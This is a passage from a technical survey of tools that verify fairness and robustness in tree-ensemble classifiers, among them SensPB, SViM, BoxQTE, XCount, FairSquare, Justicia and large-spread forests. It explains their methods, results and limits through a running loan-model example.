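Ahmad and colleagues built a verifier called SensPB for two-class boosted models. It uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities whose variables can only be 0 or 1. They compare adding up leaf values to a knapsack problem and argue that these constraints suit it better than a general SMT formula.

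Each copy has one variable for every threshold and one for every node of every tree. A node's variable is 1 if the input reaches that node. When the input reaches a node, the variable for its "yes" branch must be 1 if the node's condition holds, and the variable for its "no" branch must be 1 if it doesn't. For the loan model, each copy needs four threshold variables: income below 40, income below 60, debt below 50 and g = 0. The first three must be equal in both copies, so the solver has five threshold variables to set instead of eight.

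The last two constraints set the confidence margin p by requiring one score to be at least δ and the other at most −δ, where

δ = ln((0.5 + p) / (0.5 − p)).

For p = 0.15, which requires 65% confidence in both decisions, δ is about 0.62.

The constraints need whole numbers, so SensPB multiplies each leaf value by a precision factor α and rounds the result. It rounds up in the copy that needs a high score and down in the copy that needs a low one. This rounding never hides a real violation, so if SensPB reports that no pair exists, none does. However, a pair it reports may fall short of the required scores by up to (M + 1)/α, where M is the number of trees. With Ahmad and colleagues' setting, this limit is about 0.1, so a decision that should have 65% confidence might have only 63%. Running the model on the pair reveals any shortfall.

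Greater precision adds little to the running time. On one model, Ahmad and colleagues raised α from 100 to a million, and the time stayed between about 16 and 22 seconds. Raising the margin p from 0.15 to 0.4 had a much larger effect, increasing the time from 16 seconds to 18 minutes.

They compared SensPB with their own implementation of an earlier SMT encoding and with Veritas. Each run checked one feature and had a limit of one hour. These are the average times per feature for five of the models:

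| Model | Trees | Depth | Features | SensPB | SMT | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 6 | 11 | 2.8 s | 2.8 s | 2.5 s |
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| Cod-RNA | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 346 s |
| MNIST, two digits | 50 | 6 | 784 | 15 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| IJCNN | 60 | 8 | 23 | 331 s | over 1 hour | out of memory |

The comparison with Veritas is uneven because Veritas searched for the largest possible difference between the two scores, while SensPB could stop at the first pair that met the margin. Finding the largest difference also may not show whether the decision can change, because both scores can be on the same side of zero.

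With p = 0.15, the Cod-RNA and IJCNN models were sensitive to every one of their features. Models trained to resist attacks were sensitive to fewer features, with the share falling from 36% to 18% for breast cancer and from 80% to 44% for diabetes. A useful model has to be sensitive to some features, but these results suggest that if a model uses a protected attribute at all, there will often be some possible input for which changing that attribute reverses a fairly confident decision.

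### Ignoring leaves that cannot differ

Varshney and colleagues returned to MILP for their verifier, SViM, because MILP can also search for the pair of inputs that best meets a given goal. Simply encoding two copies of the ensemble with Kantchelian and colleagues' method was slower than SensPB, so SViM adds constraints that exploit the similarity between the copies.

A leaf is unaffected if no question on the path to it tests a protected feature. If two inputs differ only in protected features and one reaches an unaffected leaf, the other reaches it too, so the leaf adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't affect the difference between them. In the loan model, every leaf of Trees 1 and 3 is unaffected, and so is the high-income leaf of Tree 2. Only two leaves remain, with values −1 and +0.5, so changing g can change the score by at most 1.5.

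A violation with margin p requires a difference of at least 2δ. For p = 0.2, that is about 1.69, which is more than 1.5, so the solver can prove there is no violation without examining anyone's income or debt. For p = 0.15, the required difference is only 1.24, so the solver has to examine the rest of the model.

SViM also has the solver maximize the difference between the two scores, which steers it towards a violation. Varshney and colleagues prove that the added constraints never remove a valid pair. In their experiments, the constraints made the solver up to ten times faster.

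SViM answered all 1,290 questions in a test on two-class models, including models for Adult, customer churn and German credit data. Each question concerned one feature and one of three margins, with a limit of one hour on a single processor core. SensPB ran out of time on 205 questions and the plain MILP encoding on 153. On the 1,103 questions that took at least a second, SViM was on average about five times as fast as SensPB and eight times as fast as plain MILP.

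SViM also handles models with more than two classes. Varshney and colleagues know of no earlier sensitivity verifier for such models. On 538 questions about them, SViM was about 15 times as fast as plain MILP, which ran out of time on 256.

The abstract reports that SViM scales to 800 trees of depth 8, but the list of two-class models shows that these figures come from different ensembles. The 800-tree model, trained on German credit data, has an average depth of 4 or 5, and the models of depth 8 have 60 trees.

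### Counterexamples that describe nobody

A solver may return any pair that satisfies the constraints, however unrealistic. For a model trained on Adult, one search found an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay and has capital gains of $10,585. Changing this person's sex changes the prediction. The nearest training record describes a 40-year-old who works 48 hours a week for a private company and has no capital gains. If an auditor showed a bank such a pair, the bank could reasonably answer that no such person will ever apply.

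Varshney and colleagues offer two ways to find more realistic pairs. One changes the solver's objective to favour common feature values. For each feature, the program calculates the share of training records that falls between neighbouring thresholds. It multiplies these shares over all features and both inputs, and looks for the pair with the highest product. MILP can only maximise sums, so the program adds the logarithms of the shares instead. The new objective affects which pair the solver reports, but not whether it finds one.

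The other method excludes regions that contain no training records. An SMT solver finds up to 1,500 of these regions, each a box defined by limits on at most three features, and SViM then requires both inputs to lie outside them. If SViM finds no pair, one may still exist inside an excluded box, and a future applicant may belong there.

Varshney and colleagues measured the distance from each counterexample region to the nearest training record, using only the unprotected features. The average distance was 0.57 for the ordinary search, 0.31 when SViM excluded empty boxes, 0.26 when it preferred common values, and 0.17 when it did both. The combination gave a closer counterexample than the ordinary search in about 86% of cases and a more distant one in about 12%.

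On Adult, the data-aware search found a self-employed 46-year-old with a doctorate who works 50 hours a week and has no capital gains. This person is far more plausible than the unpaid 86-year-old, and the distance fell from 0.99 to 0.11. But when the search changes the person's sex from male to female, the relationship stays "Husband", although the dataset has a separate category for wives. The person's education is also coded as 13, which stands for a bachelor's degree rather than a doctorate in the nearest training record.

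Both oddities are possible because the first method treats features as independent. Suppose 40% of the records are marked "husband" and a third are marked "female". The method would estimate that about 13% of people are female husbands, even if the data contained none. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that this method works less well when features depend strongly on each other. Their distance measure also cannot detect a female husband, because it leaves out sex.

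Gisolfi suggests that experts could write rules to exclude impossible people, such as that married people must have reached the legal age for marriage, but notes that listing all such rules would be difficult. Gisolfi instead requires both members of a pair to be close to training records. If the allowed distance is small enough, this would exclude female husbands unless the data contained some.

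This restriction could also hide real discrimination. In the loan model, g changes the decision only for applicants with incomes from 40 to below 60 and debts of 50 or more. Suppose nobody with g = 0 in that range has applied, perhaps because they expected a rejection. A search that stays close to past applicants would then miss the only group the model treats unequally. A lender could avoid this by using the unrestricted search to produce proofs and the data-aware search to find examples.

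Counterexamples may also affect few of the people a model assesses. Gisolfi checked about 40,700 test records from Adult against the known counterexample regions of each of the ten forests. Between 1 and 303 records fell into such a region, depending on the forest.

### Conditions that guarantee equal treatment

Few models pass a fairness check that covers every possible input. In an earlier study cited in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, an SMT-based method verified only 2 of 40 models as fair. A failed check is not very informative, because a model fails whether the protected attribute can change the decision for one unusual input or for half the population. Calzavara and colleagues therefore wrote a program that describes the people for whom the attribute can never change the decision.

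The program first finds a set of boxes that together contain every input whose decision could change with the protected attribute. It uses the analysis that Calzavara and colleagues developed for resilience, treating the protected attribute as the only feature an attacker can change. The boxes may also contain some inputs whose decision does not depend on the attribute, but changing the attribute cannot change the decision for anyone outside them.

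The loan model has one such box, for incomes from 40 to below 60 and debts of 50 or more. An applicant is outside it if their income is below 40, their income is 60 or more, or their debt is below 50. Any one of these conditions guarantees that g makes no difference, and a loan officer could apply them without knowing anything about the trees.

With many boxes, listing the space outside them directly could produce an exponential number of pieces. The program instead starts with short conditions and makes them longer only when necessary. Suppose a second model has two boxes:

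- Box A: income from 40 to below 60, debt of 50 or more
- Box B: income from 50 to below 80, debt from 30 to below 70

In the first round, the program tests each condition that excludes at least one of the boxes. It keeps "income below 40", "income 80 or more" and "debt below 30" because each excludes both. "Income 60 or more" excludes only A, and "debt 70 or more" excludes only B. In the second round, the program combines conditions that each exclude only one box. "Income 60 or more and debt 70 or more" excludes both boxes, as does "income below 50 and debt below 50". Together, the five conditions it keeps cover everyone outside the boxes.

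Longer conditions take more rounds. The program skips any combination that a shorter condition already covers, because it would add nobody new. The user can stop after any round, and every condition found by then is still a valid guarantee. If the program runs to the end, the conditions cover everything outside the boxes.

Calzavara and colleagues tested the program on random forests with sex as the protected attribute. They used Adult, a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants, and Health, a dataset for predicting mortality. These are the results after six rounds for their largest forests in the precision experiment, with 13 trees of depth 6:

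| Dataset | Test cases inside the boxes | Test cases without a guarantee | Time for six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.6% | 0.6% | about 30 minutes |
| German credit | 37.5% | 41.5% | 5 minutes |
| Health | 2.0% | 2.0% | 13 seconds |

On Adult and Health, the conditions covered every test case outside the boxes. On German credit, they missed 4% of the test cases, which a seventh round then covered. The times do not include finding the boxes, which took about six seconds for the Adult forest.

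A list of conditions is readable only if it is short. Six rounds produced hundreds of conditions for the Adult and German credit forests, but a few covered most of the test cases. The ten most useful conditions covered around 90% for Adult and Health, and the top 20 covered 80% for German credit. They were less useful for unusual people, as the top 20 for Adult covered only about 30% of randomly generated inputs.

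Sex cannot change the German credit forest's assessment of credit risk for anyone who has no checking account, has savings of a known amount and has no other instalment plans. The same is true for anyone with no checking account and no serious problems in their credit history who asks for between 250 and about 7,500 marks.

The program's running time grows exponentially with the number and depth of the trees, and the forests in these experiments were far smaller than the ensembles that SensPB and SViM can check. For a large model, it may be realistic to find a discriminating pair but not to describe everyone who is safe from discrimination.

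### When the model does not use the attribute

A model passes the sensitivity check automatically if it never receives the protected attribute or, as Gisolfi points out, if it gives everyone the same answer. Gisolfi therefore recommends balancing fairness against accuracy instead of optimising either alone.

Removing the attribute does not remove features that are correlated with it. Suppose the lender replaces the question about g in Tree 2 with a question about which of two districts the applicant lives in, and that 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 live in the favoured district. If income and debt are uniformly distributed and independent of group and district, the lender approves 60% of applicants from the favoured district and 50% from the other. It therefore approves 59% of group 1 and 51% of group 0. The gap was 10 percentage points when the model used g directly, and it is still 8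 although no applicant's decision now depends on g.

A verifier can detect this if the user lets the district vary together with g. SensPB, SViM and Calzavara and colleagues' program all accept several protected features. In Gisolfi's experiments on the Adult dataset, changing marital status alone could reverse the vote of every tree in three of the ten forests. Varying such features together with sex also lets the solver change a record from male and husband to female and wife.

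But someone first has to suspect that the district is a proxy for g. The check cannot establish this, because it would find the same sensitive pair even if both groups were spread evenly over the two districts. If the lender had a legitimate reason to consider a feature, such as income, adding that feature to the protected set would make almost any useful model fail the check.

The districts matter here because of where people live, which can be learned from population data but not from the trees. Calzavara and colleagues chose a definition of fairness that does not depend on such data, which lets their guarantees hold for every possible input. They regard verifying group fairness as complementary. In the example, only comparing approval rates would reveal the 8-percentage-point gap without anyone first suspecting the district.

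## How large is the unfairness across groups and inputs?

A sensitive pair proves that a protected attribute can change a decision, but doesn't show how often it does. In the loan model, g changes the decision for applicants with an income of at least 40 but below 60 and a debt of 50 or more. If income and debt are uniformly distributed, this is 10% of applicants. If the upper income threshold were 40.01 instead of 60, the share would be 0.005%, but a yes-or-no verifier would give the same answer in both cases.

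On a fixed dataset, the lender can count how many decisions change with g or compare the two groups' approval rates, but the result may not hold for other applicants. If the true approval rates are 50% and 60% and the dataset has 100 applicants from each group, the observed gap has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. One such dataset might show almost no gap and another a gap of nearly 20 points.

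To cover all possible applicants, a program has to add up the sizes of boxes. It can measure size by volume, which treats all possible inputs as equally important, or by probability, which requires a distribution of applicants.

### Adding up the counterexamples

Zhao and colleagues developed BoxQTE, a tool that measures by volume how much of the input space a model treats fairly. An input x counts as unfair if some other input x′ receives a different decision, has a different value for a protected attribute and differs on every other feature by at most a set tolerance. The tool ignores any x on which the model's confidence is not above a threshold κ. The fairness measure is

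1 − (volume of confident inputs that are unfair) / (volume of all confident inputs).

In the loan model with no tolerance, all inputs count at κ = 0.5 and 10% are unfair, so the measure is 90%. At κ = 0.7, two of the ten boxes drop out because their scores of +0.5 and −0.5 give a confidence of 0.62. The remaining boxes fill 85% of the input space. The rejected applicants in the sensitive region still count because their confidence is 0.73, and they fill 5% of the space, so the measure is 1 − 0.05/0.85, or about 94%. At κ = 0.8, these applicants drop out too, and the measure rises to 100%. The confidence requirement applies only to x, whereas the margin that Ahmad and colleagues use applies to both members of a pair.

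With a tolerance, the measure also counts differences in outcome that g did not cause. Suppose a model ignores g and approves everyone with an income of 50 or more. If the tolerance on income is 10, an applicant with income 52 counts as unfair because someone from the other group with income 48 is rejected. About 20% of applicants would count as unfair in this way. A higher κ can exclude many such cases, since models are often less confident near a decision boundary.

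BoxQTE uses an SMT solver to find the relevant boxes:

- One query finds an output configuration with confidence above κ. The program then forbids that configuration and repeats the query to find the next.
- For each configuration found, another query looks for configurations with the opposite decision that contain a counterpart for some of its inputs. The program calculates which part of the original box each of them affects. These parts can overlap, so it measures the volume of their union.
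- A separate query finds configurations with confidence of κ or less, whose volume the program subtracts from the total.

The program can stop at any time and report bounds. Let T be the volume of the whole input space, L the volume of the low-confidence boxes found so far, C the volume of the confident boxes it has finished checking, and U the volume of the unfair inputs in them. Then

(C − U) / (T − L) ≤ fairness measure ≤ (T − L − U) / (T − L).

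Inputs the program has not finished checking count as unfair in the lower bound and as fair in the upper bound. In the loan model at κ = 0.5, the measure is between 80% and 100% once the program has checked all incomes except those from 40 to below 60. Checking the two boxes in the sensitive region narrows this to between 80% and 90%. After the last two boxes, both bounds are 90%.

BoxQTE checks large boxes first because they narrow the bounds fastest. In one test, the gap between the bounds after 250 seconds was 0.014 with this rule and 0.605 without it. The rule hardly affected the total time.

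### How much of the input space is unfair?

Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3, trained on five datasets. Besides Adult and German credit, they used a dataset on reoffending called COMPAS, a bank's marketing records and a study of law students. These are some of the results with no tolerance and κ = 0.5:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Unfair share of inputs | Time |
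|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 8.17% | 102 s |
| German credit | sex | 2.19% | 31 s |
| COMPAS | sex | 1.46% | 34 s |
| Adult | age | 0.36% | 26 s |
| German credit | age | 0.04% | 27 s |
| Adult | race | 0% | under 0.1 s |

A yes-or-no verifier would report "sensitive" for each of the first five rows, although the largest share is about 200 times the smallest. The Adult model's trees probably never test race, given how little time its result for race took.

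Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier tool that measures this for tree ensembles, so they built a baseline, CegarQuant, using ideas from two neural-network verifiers. CegarQuant checks whether a region contains a counterexample. If it does, CegarQuant splits the region in two and checks each half. If not, it marks the region as fair. This gives only a lower bound on the fairness measure.

The comparison covered 25 combinations of dataset, property and tolerance, with a limit of ten minutes each. BoxQTE finished all 25, in 131 seconds on average. Three versions of CegarQuant, which split regions in different ways, finished 5, 9 and 6 of them.

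The advantage came mostly from the 15 cases with a tolerance, none of which CegarQuant finished. Without a tolerance, the version that splits regions at the trees' thresholds finished nine of ten cases and was faster than BoxQTE on three. A tolerance of 10 moves the edges of the unfair regions 10 away from those thresholds, which is probably why splitting there no longer separates fair inputs from unfair ones.

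Once BoxQTE has found the unfair regions, it can also generate examples from them. For age in the German credit model, it produced almost a million in 32 seconds, while the best of four testing methods found 1,930 in an hour. The testing methods had a harder task because they could only run the model, not inspect its trees.

BoxQTE's running time grows with the number of pairs of boxes, and Zhao and colleagues say larger ensembles remain a challenge. The shares also measure parts of the input space, not of the population. An unpaid 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week counts as much as a typical employee, so the 8.17% for the bank model could correspond to almost none of the bank's customers or to most of them. The formula for the bounds would still hold with probabilities in place of volumes, but the program would then need the probability of every region.

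### Counting sensitive cells

Naik and colleagues count cells instead of measuring volume. Their tool, XCount, cuts the input space along every threshold in the ensemble, which gives 12 cells for the loan model. A cell is sensitive if moving to another cell with the same unprotected features changes the score by more than G, an amount the user chooses. The user also limits how many protected-feature thresholds the move may cross.

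Under this definition, a cell can be sensitive even if the decision does not change. With G = 1, all eight of the loan model's cells for incomes below 60 are sensitive because switching g changes the score by 1.5, but the decision changes in only two of them. Those two make up 17% of all the model's cells but only 10% of the volume, because the cells differ in size.

XCount represents trees as algebraic decision diagrams, which are decision diagrams that end in numbers. A single diagram for the whole ensemble soon becomes too large, so XCount works on one pair of protected values at a time. It fixes g at 0 in one copy of the model and at 1 in the other. This determines the outcome of every test on g, so XCount can remove the unreachable branches. It then subtracts one copy from the other tree by tree and adds up the differences.

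In the loan model, only Tree 2 tests g, so the difference in score is 1.5 for incomes below 60 and zero otherwise. The diagram for the whole model therefore only needs to test whether the income is below 60. This shortcut works only for measuring changes in the score. To count changed decisions, the program would also need Trees 1 and 3, because they help determine the score's sign.

The counts for different pairs can overlap. Suppose age is the protected feature and the trees have thresholds at 30 and 50. XCount compares people under 30 with people aged at least 30 but under 50, and then compares that middle group with people aged 50 or over. A cell in the middle group may be sensitive in both comparisons, so adding the two counts would count it twice.

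To avoid this, XCount keeps a random sample of sensitive cells. Before adding cells from a new comparison, it removes any sampled cells that the comparison also covers, so each cell can enter the final sample through only one comparison. If the sample grows too large, the program discards each cell with probability ½ and halves the sampling rate p. The final estimate is the sample size divided by p. For example, 5,000 cells sampled at a rate of 1 in 1,024 give an estimate of about 5.1 million.

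Naik and colleagues prove that the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. They set both ε and δ to 0.1, which in practice requires a sample of about 6,600 cells, regardless of how many cells are sensitive. An estimate of zero does not prove that the model has no sensitive cells, because the error bound can fail in up to one run in ten.

XCount was tested on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using boosted models with 10 to 100 trees and depths from 3 to 6. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. For comparison, the same problems were written as logical formulas for two general-purpose counters, Ganak, which counts exactly, and ApproxMC, which gives estimates with the same kind of guarantee as XCount.

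| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak | 721 |
| ApproxMC | 579 |
| Single diagram | 153 |

Where Ganak provided an exact count, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. A separate test on 509 problems from Adult shows how much each step helps. XCount solved 345 of them. It solved only 197 when it added the trees together before subtracting the copies, and 289 when it merged the counts exactly instead of by sampling. The single diagram solved 68.

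XCount still failed on about half of the problems in the main test, and it solved fewer than half of those with more than 400 split conditions. The largest Adult model had 712 conditions and the largest model of handwritten digits had 4,597.

The number of sensitive cells is useful for comparing similar models. Naik and colleagues trained models on the Adult dataset with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages complex trees. They divided the input space along the thresholds of all the models, since otherwise a model with more thresholds would have more cells to count. Stronger regularisation tended to reduce the number of sensitive cells, while accuracy stayed at about 86%.

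They also suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Such a rule would need a different measure of size to protect applicants, because most applicants could fall within 1% of the cells.

### Approval rates in a population

Group fairness depends on how common each kind of applicant is. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, describe the applicants with a population model, a short program that generates random people. Their verifier, FairSquare, checks whether

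P(approve | minority) / P(approve | majority) > 1 − ε.

In one example, FairSquare checks a hiring program that never uses ethnicity. The program hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus their college's rank is greater than −5. In the population model, members of the minority tend to attend colleges ranked five places lower. With ε = 0.1, FairSquare proves that the program is unfair. If the program multiplies experience by five before subtracting the rank, FairSquare proves that it is fair.

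FairSquare uses an SMT solver to find boxes inside the region of people who are hired, and adds up the boxes' probabilities. This gives a lower bound on the hiring rate that rises as FairSquare finds more boxes. Boxes of people who are not hired give an upper bound in the same way. The hiring rule compares two features, so its region has a slanted edge that boxes can only approximate. For trees that test one feature at a time, a finite number of boxes can fill the region exactly.

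The bounds often settle the question before the rates are exact. In the loan model, the approval rates of 0.5 and 0.6 have a ratio of about 0.83. Suppose a program has checked every case except incomes from 40 to below 60, so both rates are known to be between 0.4 and 0.6. If it finds that everyone with g = 1 in this range is approved, the rate for g = 1 is exactly 0.6. If it then finds that applicants in this range with g = 0 and a debt of 50 or more are rejected, the rate for g = 0 is at most 0.5. The ratio is then at most about 0.83, which is too low for ε = 0.1 regardless of the result for the last box, where g = 0 and debt is below 50.

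The program would need that box to check the "80% rule", a guideline against hiring discrimination that calls for a ratio of at least 0.8. Without the box, the ratio could be as low as 0.67. The loan model passes this rule but fails the requirement with ε = 0.1, so the result also depends on the tolerance.

### How the assumed distribution changes the answer

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2021), in *Justicia*, give an example of a decision tree for health insurance. It accepts people with high fitness if their income is at least 0.29, and people with lower fitness if their income is at least 0.69, on scales from 0 to 1. In the whole population, 41% have high fitness, 93% pass the lower income threshold and 9% pass the higher one. If fitness and income are independent, the acceptance rate is

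0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.09 ≈ 0.43.

The tree does not use age, so applying these figures to everyone gives the same acceptance rate for people above and below 40. But fitness falls and income rises with age. Using separate figures for each age group, Ghosh and colleagues calculate that the tree accepts 18% of the older group and 72% of the younger.

Their verifier, Justicia, calculates such rates with stochastic satisfiability, which finds the probability that a logical formula is true when its variables are random. It can also check equalized odds, a form of group fairness that compares people with the same actual outcome. For the lender, this means that approval rates are equal across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. To check this, Justicia keeps the same formula but uses the probabilities for people with the given outcome.

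Justicia can also search for the highest and lowest rates among groups defined by several protected attributes. On the Adult dataset, the ratio between the lowest and highest rates fell from about 0.9 for five racial groups to 0.3 for 40 groups defined by race, sex and age. Dividing groups further can never raise this ratio, because a group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates. But the size of the fall shows that comparing only racial groups can miss much of the disparity.

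Justicia took at most 0.2 seconds to check a single decision tree on each of four datasets. FairSquare took between 5 and 37 seconds on three of them and exceeded 15 minutes on Adult.

Separate figures for each group leave out relationships among the other features, such as income and debt. In *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (2022), Ghosh, Basu and Meel represent these relationships with a Bayesian network. In a test with five features, the true ratio between the groups' approval rates averaged 0.089. Their method gave 0.094, while Justicia, FairSquare and a third verifier each gave at least 0.233. FairSquare's result may reflect the population model it received, since the hiring example published with FairSquare includes a dependence between features.

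The graphical-model method works only for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If every feature is yes-or-no, an ensemble of one-split trees is a linear classifier, because each tree adds one of two fixed amounts. The method should therefore work for such ensembles, but not for deeper trees, whose outputs depend on combinations of features.

### Which tools work for tree ensembles?

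Group fairness over a distribution is less well served than individual fairness. SensPB and SViM check sensitivity in ensembles with hundreds of trees, and *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) verifies individual fairness in ensembles with abstract interpretation. The main verifiers for group fairness have a record on much simpler models:

| Tool | What it measures | Models in its experiments |
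|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | group fairness | single trees, linear models, small neural networks |
| Justicia | group fairness, including equalized odds | single trees, linear models, logical rules |
| Graphical-model method | group fairness, including equalized odds | linear models |
| BoxQTE | unfair share of the input space | ensembles of 50 trees, depth 3 |
| XCount | number of sensitive cells | ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, depth 3 to 6 |

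FairSquare's language can express a tree ensemble, since it allows conditions and addition. But FairSquare ran out of time on a single tree for Adult, so it probably couldn't verify a large ensemble. Later work has made this kind of verification faster for neural networks. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports a median of 4 seconds on problems from FairSquare's benchmark, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare.

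*Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) describes FairRepair, a tool that changes an unfair random forest until it meets a group fairness requirement, while limiting how many decisions change. Its guarantee applies to a given dataset, not to a distribution.

Sampling is the most practical option for a large ensemble. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) introduces VeriFair, which samples people from a population model, runs the classifier on them and stops when it can give a verdict with the required confidence. The user can make the probability of error as small as they like, but not zero.

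Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows how many samples are enough. To estimate a rate to within t with an error probability of at most δ, one needs

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

random applicants. For t = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is about 26,500. Using that many from each group gives the approval gap to within two percentage points, with a probability of at least 98%. The number of trees does not appear in the formula, and even a large ensemble can process 53,000 applicants quickly.

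One can also estimate the shares in BoxQTE's table by sampling random inputs and trying every value of the protected attribute for each. But sampling cannot prove that a share is exactly zero, and it does not describe the regions where the unfairness occurs.

Both sampling and exact calculation rely on the population model. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (2020) points out that a group fairness guarantee for a probabilistic model holds in practice only if that model describes real data accurately. A lender therefore has to recheck its approval rates when its applicants change.

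## Can ensembles be built so that they are easy to verify?

A lender can train an ensemble whose structure rules out the cases that are hard to verify, or shrink the ensemble it already has. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) calls the first approach verifiable learning. Verification is NP-hard in general because the conditions in different trees can conflict. The paper's large-spread ensembles prevent such conflicts within a chosen radius.

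### Keeping thresholds apart

Suppose three trees all classify an input correctly by majority vote, and they test the same feature with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. The feature's value is 11, and an attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 flips the first tree's vote, and raising it above 12 flips the second's. No value is both at most 10 and above 12, so the attacker can flip only one vote at a time and the decision is robust. Checking each tree separately would miss this, because it would find two vulnerable trees, enough to change the majority.

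The thresholds 12 and 17 cannot cause this problem. They are 5 apart, and the values within reach of the attacker span only 4. An ensemble is large-spread for a radius r if

|v − v′| > 2r

for every two thresholds v and v′ that different trees use for the same feature. Within the radius, each feature can then cross thresholds in at most one tree. Changes that affect different trees use different features, so an attacker can combine them without conflict. Thresholds within one tree may be as close together as they like, because a search of that tree's leaves already takes them into account.

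The loan model is large-spread for every radius below 10 because income is the only feature that two of its trees share, and the income thresholds, 40 and 60, are 20 apart. An applicant with income 45, debt 45 and g = 1 has a score of +2.5. Within a radius of 9, the lowest reachable values are −2 from Tree 1, −1 from Tree 2 and −1 from Tree 3. These add up to −4, which is the score of an applicant with income 39, debt 50 and g = 0. Adding up each tree's worst leaf gives only a bound in an ordinary ensemble, but it gives the exact result in a large-spread ensemble when distance means the largest change in any feature.

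The user has to choose the radius before training. At a larger radius, the sum is still a valid bound, but it may be too loose to determine whether the ensemble is robust.

### The cheapest votes to change

The ensembles in the 2023 paper decide by majority vote, which makes verification easy for other measures of distance too. For each tree, the program finds the smallest change to the input that flips that tree's vote. It sorts these changes by size, takes just enough of the smallest to overturn the majority, and calculates their combined size.

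For example, suppose five trees all vote correctly. Flipping the first takes a change of 1, the second and third 2 each, and the fourth 4, while the fifth cannot be flipped within the radius. The attacker needs three votes, and the cheapest cost 1, 2 and 2. Since these changes affect different features, their combined size is:

- 2, if distance means the largest change
- √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, if it means straight-line distance
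- 5, if it means the sum of all changes

With a radius of 4, an attack exists under the first two measures but not the third. It is always best to start with the trees that need the smallest perturbation to change their vote, because every vote counts the same. For m trees with N nodes in total, the check takes time proportional to N + m log m.

### Training a large-spread forest

Ordinary training rarely produces a large-spread ensemble. Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees in their ordinary forests violated the large-spread condition, because the trees reused the same thresholds on the most important features. Selecting a large-spread subset of a given size from a forest is also NP-hard.

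The training program therefore moves thresholds as well as selecting trees. It trains up to six times as many trees as it needs, picks the first at random, and then repeatedly adds the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features. Where two thresholds are too close, it lowers the smaller and raises the larger by a random amount, repeating this until no conflicts remain. If conflicts remain after a set number of rounds, it discards the tree. For larger ensembles, the program first divides the features into groups and trains a separate set of trees on each group, since trees that share no features cannot conflict.

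These results are for forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6, at the largest radius tested. "Robust" is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose classification no permitted change can flip.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (two kinds of clothing) | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
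| MNIST (2s and 6s) | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA (malware) | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The results are ranges because Silva, the verifier used for the ordinary forests, could not decide some inputs within a second. On MNIST, even with a limit of 60 seconds per image, Silva ran for about four hours in total and left 190 images undecided. CARVE, the verifier for large-spread ensembles, decided all the images in 129 seconds and used 0.03 gigabytes of memory, compared with 64 for Silva.

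Robustness improved in all four cases, probably because an attacker has to move features further to cross several thresholds. By contrast, the ensemble that Kantchelian and colleagues hardened against attacks in 2016 became too difficult to solve exactly.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. On REWEMA, the large-spread forest loses 10 percentage points of accuracy on normal inputs and gains 10 on inputs altered by an ideal attacker, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than half of all inputs come from such an attacker. This threshold is about 10% for Fashion-MNIST and 90% for Webspam. On MNIST, the large-spread forest loses no accuracy on normal inputs.

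The gain in certainty also varied between datasets. Silva had already determined the robustness of the ordinary REWEMA and Webspam forests to the nearest percentage point, so giving up accuracy on those datasets made verification faster but the result hardly more precise.

Small forests lost less accuracy. With 25 trees of depth 4, the loss was at most 2 points on any dataset. Training took under 150 seconds for forests of up to 75 trees, but half an hour for the Webspam forest in the table, because each new tree had to avoid the thresholds of all the others.

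### Boosted trees

To attack a boosted ensemble, an attacker generally has to weigh how far the input must move to change a tree's output against how much that change affects the score. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* shows that this trade-off disappears when distance is measured by the largest change to any feature. The attacker can then reach the worst leaf within the radius in every tree at once, so the verifier only has to add up those leaves' scores, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

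When the changes share a budget, the task is still an NP-hard knapsack problem, but a program can solve it quickly if each change uses a small whole number of budget units. The applicant discussed earlier has a score of +8 and a budget of 10. One feature can lower the score by 7 using 6 units, and two others can each lower it by 5 using 5 units. The program processes the features one at a time and records the largest possible reduction for every budget from 0 to 10. After the first two features, the largest reduction is 5 for a budget of 5 and 7 for a budget of 10. Adding the third feature to the result for a budget of 5 gives a reduction of 10 for a budget of 10, so the score can fall to −2.

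Real distances are rarely whole numbers, so the program multiplies them by a power of ten. Keeping more digits makes the table larger. To keep the table small, the program can round the distances down and the budget up. This may cause false alarms, but it never causes the program to miss an attack.

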